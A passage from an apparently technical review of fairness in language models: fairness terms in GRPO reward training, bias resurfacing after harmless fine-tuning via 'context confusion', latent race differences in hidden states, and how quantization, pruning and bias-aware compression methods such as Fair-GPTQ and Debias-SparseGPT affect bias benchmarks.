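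standardised reward − αd(rᵢ − r̄) + αd′(sᵢ − s̄)

where sᵢ is its reward after the swap, under the other prompt, and s̄ is the average of those rewards. When both gaps are positive, a response loses credit for scoring well under its own prompt and gains credit for scoring well under the other.

We can see the difference by applying each method to the response with rewards of 10 and 2 and the response with rewards of 5 and 5. Suppose answers to both prompts average 5 under their own prompt and 3 after the swap, the standard deviation is 3 throughout, and α is 0.1.

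| Training | Rewards of 10 and 2 | Rewards of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Reward symmetrization | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reward expectation matching | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Transformed version | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Ordinary GRPO strongly favors the tailored response. Reward expectation matching has no effect here, because both prompts have an average reward of 5. The transformed version almost removes the tailored response's lead, and would reverse it if d and d′ were slightly larger than 2.

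Even this version treats two answers as equivalent if the reward model scores them equally. Suppose the language model recommends nursing to women and medicine to men, and the reward model scores both careers equally for either sex. Both gaps are then zero, so the fairness term does not penalize the stereotype.

The method in *MaD-RL* could address this case, since it rewards a model for producing different kinds of answers in chosen proportions. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer is the target share for that kind of answer minus its actual share. If 12 of 16 responses recommend nursing and the target is half, each of those 12 gets −0.25 and each of the others gets +0.25. But a developer has to define the categories and set the targets, and Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on the languages a model writes in, not on demographic groups.

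### Helpfulness and bias rose together

Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, the test of yes-or-no decisions, and the lowest accuracy on the difference-awareness questions that call for equal treatment. It also scored worst on all four criteria that three language models used to judge the free-text answers: whether they gave the same substance, assumed the same ability, kept the same tone and avoided needless remarks about the person's group.

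Adding fairness terms changed the reward little on prompts that mention no group. The judges scored the transformed version highest. However, its answers still earned between 0.41 and 0.97 more reward under their own prompt than answers swapped in from the other prompt in the pair, whereas the starting model showed almost no such difference. With plain reward expectation matching, the DiscrimEval gap ended up much larger than the starting model's, which might be expected because the term mostly changes how much each prompt counts.

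One sample question is how to help a white or Black grandmother find a Medicare plan. For the Black grandmother, ordinary GRPO produced advice about "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and disparities in care. The transformed version listed practical steps for both. The judges gave the pair of answers from ordinary GRPO 47 points out of 100 and the pair from the transformed version 95.

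The evidence for greater helpfulness is weaker than it looks, because training maximised the same reward model score that is used to measure helpfulness. Several sample answers, including some from models trained with fairness terms, cite statistics that look invented. Others wrongly list Test Track, a ride in Florida, among the rides at Disneyland in California.

The gap's growth on DiscrimEval also needs careful interpretation. Demir and colleagues report the gap in log-odds, which can widen simply because a model becomes more confident, and they don't report how many decisions changed. The judges' scores don't have this problem, and they changed in the same direction.

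Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after this stage in a study of how a chatbot treats users with different names. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. OpenAI's training may have included other measures against bias, and its models, unlike Meta's, hadn't started from data chosen to contain no people. Every prompt in Meta's main experiment named a race or gender, which gave the model far more opportunity to learn to tailor its responses than ordinary training would. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on which responses are rewarded and where the model starts.

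### Forced choices and free text

Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse in free text. DiscrimEval uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and response matching directly equalises next-token probabilities. In a long answer, small differences have many chances to appear. If the two prompts have a 0.5% chance of producing different tokens at each position, 400-token answers have an 87% chance of diverging at least once. After that, each answer continues from its own text, whereas the fairness term always compares the two prompts after identical text.

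In the sample answers, when a white person asked how to reach a savings goal, the model trained with response matching said that race had no bearing on reaching the goal and gave standard advice. It gave a Black person much of the same advice, along with suggestions about Black-led institutions, churches and community workshops.

BBQ did not detect the problem. Every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, was more accurate than the starting model when the context supplied the answer and less biased when it didn't. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model fairer.

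Other studies also find that answer format can change how biased a model appears, though free text doesn't always show more bias. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three models 360 of BBQ's gender questions in several formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. This is partly because models declined to name anyone more often in free text, so the lower score may reflect abstention more than a weaker stereotype.

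*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned BBQ's scenes into story openings and had ten models continue them. Models with higher bias scores on multiple-choice questions did not write more biased stories. Lum and colleagues similarly found that standard tests identified the least biased model for realistic writing no more often than chance.

### The weight and the mix of prompts

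Demir and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the transformed version. Larger weights reduced the DiscrimEval gap, but 0.2 also lowered the reward, the judges' scores and accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. The fairness term was therefore strong enough to compete with the reward, so too small a weight doesn't fully explain why it failed to stop bias from growing.

They chose a weight of 0.1, which got the best score from the judges. They don't describe using separate data to choose it, so the transformed version's lead may be slightly overstated. They used the same weight for plain reward expectation matching without running a separate sweep.

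A second experiment mixed invariant pairs with dependent prompts and prompts that mention no group. It applied the fairness term only to the invariant pairs, and compared reward symmetrization and the transformed version with ordinary GRPO. This mix is closer to how a developer would use the method, because a model has to learn when a person's group matters.

On free text, the judges' ratings of answers to dependent prompts fell during training with ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level with either fairness term. Models trained with either fairness term used relevant information about race and gender as much as models trained with ordinary GRPO did. On agnostic prompts, they scored higher than the ordinary GRPO models, whether the judges used the standards for invariant prompts or those for dependent ones.

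The forced-choice results were worse. The DiscrimEval gap grew to the same level with all three methods, so the fairness terms' advantage on decisions disappeared. This may be because a smaller share of the training examples carried the fairness term. The transformed version kept its accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, but it was less accurate than ordinary GRPO or reward symmetrization on questions that call for different treatment. It may have learned to ignore race and gender in some cases where they matter.

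### Judges, swaps and labels

The free-text results depend on three language-model judges, with no human ratings to check their judgments. Each judge receives one answer at a time and has to predict how it would look for the other group. It could easily miss a difference that is obvious only when the two answers are side by side, such as more adventurous suggestions for a boy than for a girl.

All three judges gave the same score in 81% of ratings on invariant pairs, but most answers scored near the maximum, so much of this agreement would occur by chance. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not a bias that all the judges share.

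Model judges may be less reliable on race than on gender. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white users, 0.67 for Black and white users and 0.34 for Hispanic and white users. That was an older judge with different instructions, but a similar weakness would matter here because almost two thirds of the Meta pairs concern race.

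The swapping rules are crude too. They don't change names, so they can't turn an answer about Emily into one about Greg. They also swap words that refer to other people in the answer. They can turn a true statement into a false one, for example by changing a statistic about women's average earnings into a claim about men's. If the reward model gives the false version a lower score, training discourages the accurate original.

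Whether that is desirable depends on the labels. Demir and colleagues label positively framed requests as invariant by default, and acknowledge that such labels involve disputable value judgements. One Black user asking about savings might welcome a pointer to a community programme, while another might find it patronising. The fairness term treats both reactions alike because the label already specifies that the answer shouldn't depend on race. Demir and colleagues plan to release the pairs but not the judges' instructions or the train-test split, which will make it harder for others to test how much the results depend on these choices.

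The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and two comparisons, Black with white and female with male. The reward model's preferences may matter most, since Kumar and colleagues found that which group a reward model favours changes with the preference data. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that favours women or Black people would show whether the fairness terms work equally well in both directions.

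## Whether fair behaviour survives later fine-tuning and compression

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (September 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on about 1,000 harmless answers about farming and animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. The models then gave far more objectionable answers to questions about gender equality among people, for example at work.

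| Model | Misaligned answers before | After training on animal breeding | After training on data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% |

An answer counted as misaligned if another language model scored it at 70 or more out of 100. The last column comes from models trained on different harmless answers, about sharing research data and open-source code. These models changed little, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase.

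Bakman and colleagues had used the same judge to screen the training answers and had removed the few it rated as misaligned, generally less than 1%. A developer who filtered the data for sexism would have found almost nothing to remove. General tests would also have missed the problem. On three broad alignment tests, the models trained on animal breeding had misalignment rates of at most 3.3%, about the same as before training.

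The rates of 29% to 51% apply to questions designed to trigger the problem, so ordinary users would probably see it less often. An OpenAI model wrote each training example and a matching test question where the same behaviour would be wrong, and another model then made the test questions harder. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above their starting level.

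Existing data can have a similar effect. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction-tuning dataset, in which the model chooses between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. They tested the model on questions such as which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee. Training on these examples produced more misaligned answers than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

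### Why harmless data can do this

Bakman and colleagues call the effect context confusion and trace it to similar hidden states. Suppose a layer computes Wx from an input x, and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW. The output for x then shifts by ΔWx, and the output for another input x′ shifts by ΔWx′. The two shifts differ by

ΔW(x − x′)

which is small if x and x′ are alike. In the original models, the questions about animals and those about people had very similar hidden states, so training on one set also moved the other. LoRA should have the same problem, because its change BA applies to every input too.

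Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Bakman and colleagues measured the average shift in hidden states on the training questions and added it to the original model's hidden states for the test questions. This produced many more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. In the second, they made the two sets of hidden states less alike during training by subtracting the test questions' average hidden state from the training questions' hidden states. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, but the models also learned the training answers less well (training loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning), which may account for part of the improvement.

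The result goes beyond the bias that BERT-era models relearned from skewed new data. It is also more serious than the drop in BBQ accuracy after harmless adapter tuning, which happened mostly because models abstained less often. However, the four models had only their developers' standard alignment training, and Bakman and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained with a fairness term would resist better.

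### Equal decisions, different hidden states

A model can pass a fairness test while its hidden states still carry information that could make it discriminate. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B decide on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other.

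The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. These counts give the gap a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a true gap of even one point is unlikely.

Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the hidden state for the white name from that for the Black name in each pair and averaged the results. The length of this average difference, μ, grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Some difference is unavoidable because the model has read two different names. In the two layers they checked, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the hidden states.

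To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to a hidden state h:

h + αμ

They did this for 32 approved applications with white-associated names. With α at 40, making the change in the most sensitive middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Moving approved applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen 2.5 14B, decisions on applications with Black-associated names were easier to change. Llama 3.1 8B also made equal decisions and had a growing internal difference, but the intervention made its answers incoherent instead of reliably reversing them.

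The intervention was very strong, since multiplying a difference of 1% by 40 produces a change 40% of the size of the hidden state. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used the differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, so the same multiplier would have produced a smaller change. Vectors of equal length would have made a better control. The experiment shows that information about race could alter the decisions, but it doesn't show that this normally happens.

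Researchers also found that a very small adapter could bring discrimination back. But the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application, so their study doesn't show that the tuning had hidden an earlier bias.

### Penalties on outputs and penalties on hidden states

On the mortgage applications tested, Gemma's approval rates and average confidence were already nearly equal across groups. A penalty on gaps in these outputs would therefore have little to correct and would leave the model's internal difference between groups in place. Later training could then make the model use that difference in its decisions.

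Equal outputs on one kind of prompt are also weak evidence of equal outputs on others. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety-trained models suppress stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests but still show them in other tasks. In question answering, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly against stereotypes, scoring 0.156 on a scale where about 0.5 is neutral.

A penalty on hidden states, such as the one Bhosale and colleagues used for medical reports, is meant to remove the information itself. This might last longer, but the penalty may act in the wrong place. In Gemma, for example, the difference would have looked much smaller in a test of the last layer than in a test of the layer before it. The name also remains in the prompt, so later training can teach the model to extract the information again.

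A model may need to recognise race to avoid racial stereotypes. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Explicit bias fell from 49.6% to 8.13% on the paper's measure, but the aligned model was more likely to associate "black" with negativity, guilt and weapons. The proposed explanation is that, in ambiguous prompts, the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. If so, removing more information about race could make this kind of bias worse.

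Neither the mortgage study nor the context-confusion study trained a model with a fairness penalty, so they don't show which kind lasts longer. A direct test would be to train the same model with each kind, fine-tune both versions on the same new data, and compare the gaps between groups.

### What quantization does to bias

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits. If the weights in a group range from −0.7 to 0.7, a common 4-bit scheme rounds them to the nearest 0.1, so 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 3 bits the steps are about 0.23, and 0.34 becomes 0.23. If fairness training had raised that weight from 0.31 to 0.34, simple 4-bit rounding would erase the change.

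Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three instruction-tuned models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each. They selected the questions that the 16-bit model never gave a stereotyped answer to, and counted how many received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

| Model | New bias, 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
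|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Most of the damage occurred when precision dropped from 4 to 3 bits. Perplexity was a poor guide to this damage, since Mistral's perplexity rose the least at 3 bits but its rate of new bias was almost three times Qwen's. Running the 16-bit model another five times would have shown how many answers change by chance. The low figures at 8 bits suggest that few do.

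Rath and Maliakkal's averages suggest that quantization mainly made the models abstain less. Between 16 and 3 bits, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which went against the stereotype, must therefore have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Because stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers rose by nearly the same amount, the ambiguous BBQ score would have stayed at about 0.11. Users would still see more stereotyped answers. Rath and Maliakkal, however, conclude that quantized models fall back on stereotypes learned in pretraining.

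In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score hadn't changed significantly. Versions with 4-bit weights changed four to six times as much as those with 8-bit weights. Within a single model, bias could worsen by up to 18.6% for some groups and improve by 14.1% for others. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

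After quantization, answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When Hua and colleagues used preference training to make a model less certain, quantization changed more of its answers. A model that only slightly prefers the fair answer after fairness training may therefore lose that preference when a developer compresses it. Training it to prefer the fair answer by a wider margin might help, but Hua and colleagues didn't test this.

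On BBQ, Hua and colleagues selected each model's answer by the average probability of its words, and the models gave "unknown" almost no probability. Most changes in answers must therefore have been from one person to the other, so this test could hardly detect the loss of abstention that Rath and Maliakkal found.

### Pruning compared with quantization

A developer can prune a model by removing the half of its weights that matter least, wherever they are, or by removing two in every four, a 2:4 pattern that some chips can process faster. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared these methods with quantization on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their fairness score combines tests of stereotypes, disparagement and preferences, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

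| Compression | Llama, BBQ accuracy | Qwen, BBQ accuracy | Llama, fairness score | Qwen, fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 83.1% | 100 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 76.1% | 84.6% | 68 | 103 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 72.9% | 78.4% | 77 | 72 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 56.8% | 72.6% | 70 | 67 |
| Wanda, half removed | 50.5% | 79.4% | 85 | 58 |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 51.0% | 81.3% | 71 | 67 |
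| Wanda, 2:4 | 37.3% | 49.5% | 94 | 75 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 43.3% | 45.7% | 90 | 58 |

Pruning usually reduced BBQ accuracy more than 4-bit quantization did, especially in the 2:4 pattern. The number of bits alone doesn't determine the damage. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, did worse on BBQ than both 4-bit methods, perhaps because it also rounds the values passed between layers.

BBQ accuracy and the fairness score often disagree. Llama pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern had the lowest BBQ accuracy in the table but the best fairness score of any compressed Llama model there. Damage to the model may explain the better fairness score, as it may for the debiased GPT-2 on StereoSet.

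Von Rad and colleagues found no significant correlation between the general performance a compressed model retained and the fairness it retained (0.36 across 17 combinations of model and method). With so few combinations, a correlation would need to be almost 0.5 to reach significance, so a moderate relationship remains possible, but even that would not make good general performance a substitute for a fairness test.

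### Fair-GPTQ and Debias-SparseGPT

GPTQ chooses rounded weights W′ that keep each layer's outputs on a sample of texts close to the original outputs WX:

‖WX − W′X‖²

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, added a fairness penalty to this objective. They used 4,212 pairs of sentences from StereoSet, one stereotyped and one counter-stereotyped. With X₀ and X₁ for a layer's inputs from the two sentences, Fair-GPTQ minimises

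‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The last term shrinks the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences. Ignoring rounding, it can reduce that difference to no less than 1/(1 + 2α) of its original size, or 83% at the usual α of 0.1. The method applies this term to two weight matrices in every layer, so the effect can build up.

For pruning, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, used the same pairs but a different last term:

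½(‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖²) + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

This term is zero when the compressed layer has the same difference between the two sentences as the original. Debias-SparseGPT is therefore designed to preserve the original model's distinctions, whereas Fair-GPTQ is designed to shrink them. Preservation is more suitable if fairness training has already produced the desired behaviour. Shrinking every difference could also remove distinctions the model needs, though preserving the differences keeps any remaining bias.

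The table compares the original model, the version with ordinary compression and the version with bias-aware compression, in that order. UnQover is a benchmark of ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown", like those in BBQ. All the models are instruction-tuned. The two papers evidently scored BBQ differently, so the BBQ figures can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Model | UnQover accuracy | BBQ accuracy | Perplexity |
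|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-GPTQ, 4-bit | Mistral 7B | 35.6%, 33.3%, 58.9% | 70.3%, 64.6%, 67.2% | 5.8, 5.9, 6.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1%, 14.0%, 26.7% | 37.8%, 48.6%, 49.3% | 7.0, 7.4, 7.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1%, 71.7%, 73.6% | 70.3%, 63.7%, 65.5% | 7.1, 7.6, 8.3 |
| Debias-SparseGPT, one weight in four removed | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1%, 35.6%, 60.5% | 76.4%, 67.1%, 70.7% | 7.0, 8.2, 8.2 |
| | Vicuna 7B | 17.4%, 17.8%, 21.5% | 41.6%, 37.0%, 37.9% | 6.9, 7.7, 7.6 |
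| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.2%, 70.6%, 74.4% | 86.3%, 85.4%, 86.6% | 7.1, 7.9, 7.9 |

Both methods beat ordinary compression in every row, but most of the gains are small. The two large gains are on UnQover, for Mistral with Fair-GPTQ and Llama with Debias-SparseGPT. Llama's gain is puzzling, because a method meant to preserve the original model doubled its accuracy. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that the original Llama was very uncertain about these questions, so small changes to its weights could change many answers. If that is right, another small change might reverse the gain. UnQover accuracy counts only abstentions, so it doesn't measure whether the remaining answers became less stereotyped.

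Fair-GPTQ runs as fast as ordinary GPTQ, but it raises perplexity in most models and slightly lowers accuracy on some general tasks. The weight α also has to be chosen carefully, because Mistral's UnQover accuracy rose to 75.5% at 0.25 but fell back to 39.5% at 0.5, where general performance also dropped. The version of Mistral without instruction tuning did not improve on UnQover.

Debias-SparseGPT is also no slower than SparseGPT. It failed on UnQover when it pruned Qwen in the 2:4 pattern, with an accuracy of 24.9% against 28.5% for SparseGPT. Adding 256 general dialogues to the sample texts raised accuracy to 47.3% for Debias-SparseGPT and 42.5% for SparseGPT, still far below the original model's 73.2%. The experiments used only English.

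### Ways to make fairness last

Repeating the fairness training at every later stage is the most direct safeguard. Bakman and colleagues tested a version of this on their privacy task, using examples rather than a fairness term. Adding 50 good answers from the affected area to the 1,000 training examples brought misalignment back to its original level, while adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce it. The developer therefore has to guess which situations the new data might affect.

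Evidence for repeating the fairness term itself during later fine-tuning comes from BERT-era classifiers, where a penalty applied during the final training worked much better than one applied earlier. Even with the penalty in place, bias can rise if the main loss is strong enough, as it did in Demir and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

Bakman and colleagues also tried adding examples of good answers to the prompt, which requires no training. Between 2 and 32 examples from the affected area almost eliminated the problem, except for Llama 3 8B on gender equality. A general instruction to pay attention to context was unreliable and sometimes made the problem worse.

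Another option is to keep the fairness training in a separate, frozen adapter and train a second adapter for each new task. A layer then computes

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

where B₁A₁ is the fairness adapter and B₂A₂ the task adapter. Later training can't overwrite the first adapter, but it can teach the second to cancel it. Jain and colleagues tried this arrangement on BERT, where it halved the gender gap but made the model less accurate. The 2026 studies of later fine-tuning and compression didn't test it on current models. Merging the fairness adapter into the main weights before quantization would also remove the protection, since the rounding would then affect both.

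Experiments directly support fairness-aware compression, but only on models that hadn't been through separate fairness training. The missing experiment is to train a model with a fairness term, compress it with both ordinary and bias-aware methods, and measure how much of the fairness improvement remains. Rath and Maliakkal propose, but did not test, simulating quantization's rounding during alignment, keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision, or briefly fine-tuning the model after quantization.

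Of these measures, only retesting after every change can show whether the others worked, though it doesn't prevent damage itself. The developer should test the exact version that users will get, ask the same questions before and after the change, and count the answers that became biased separately from those that improved, because the average stays the same if 6% of answers get worse and 6% get better. The developer should also separately check the results for each group, the abstention rate and the variation between identical runs. After fine-tuning, the test should include questions about people in a format similar to that of the new training data, because general alignment tests missed the problem in Bakman and colleagues' experiment.
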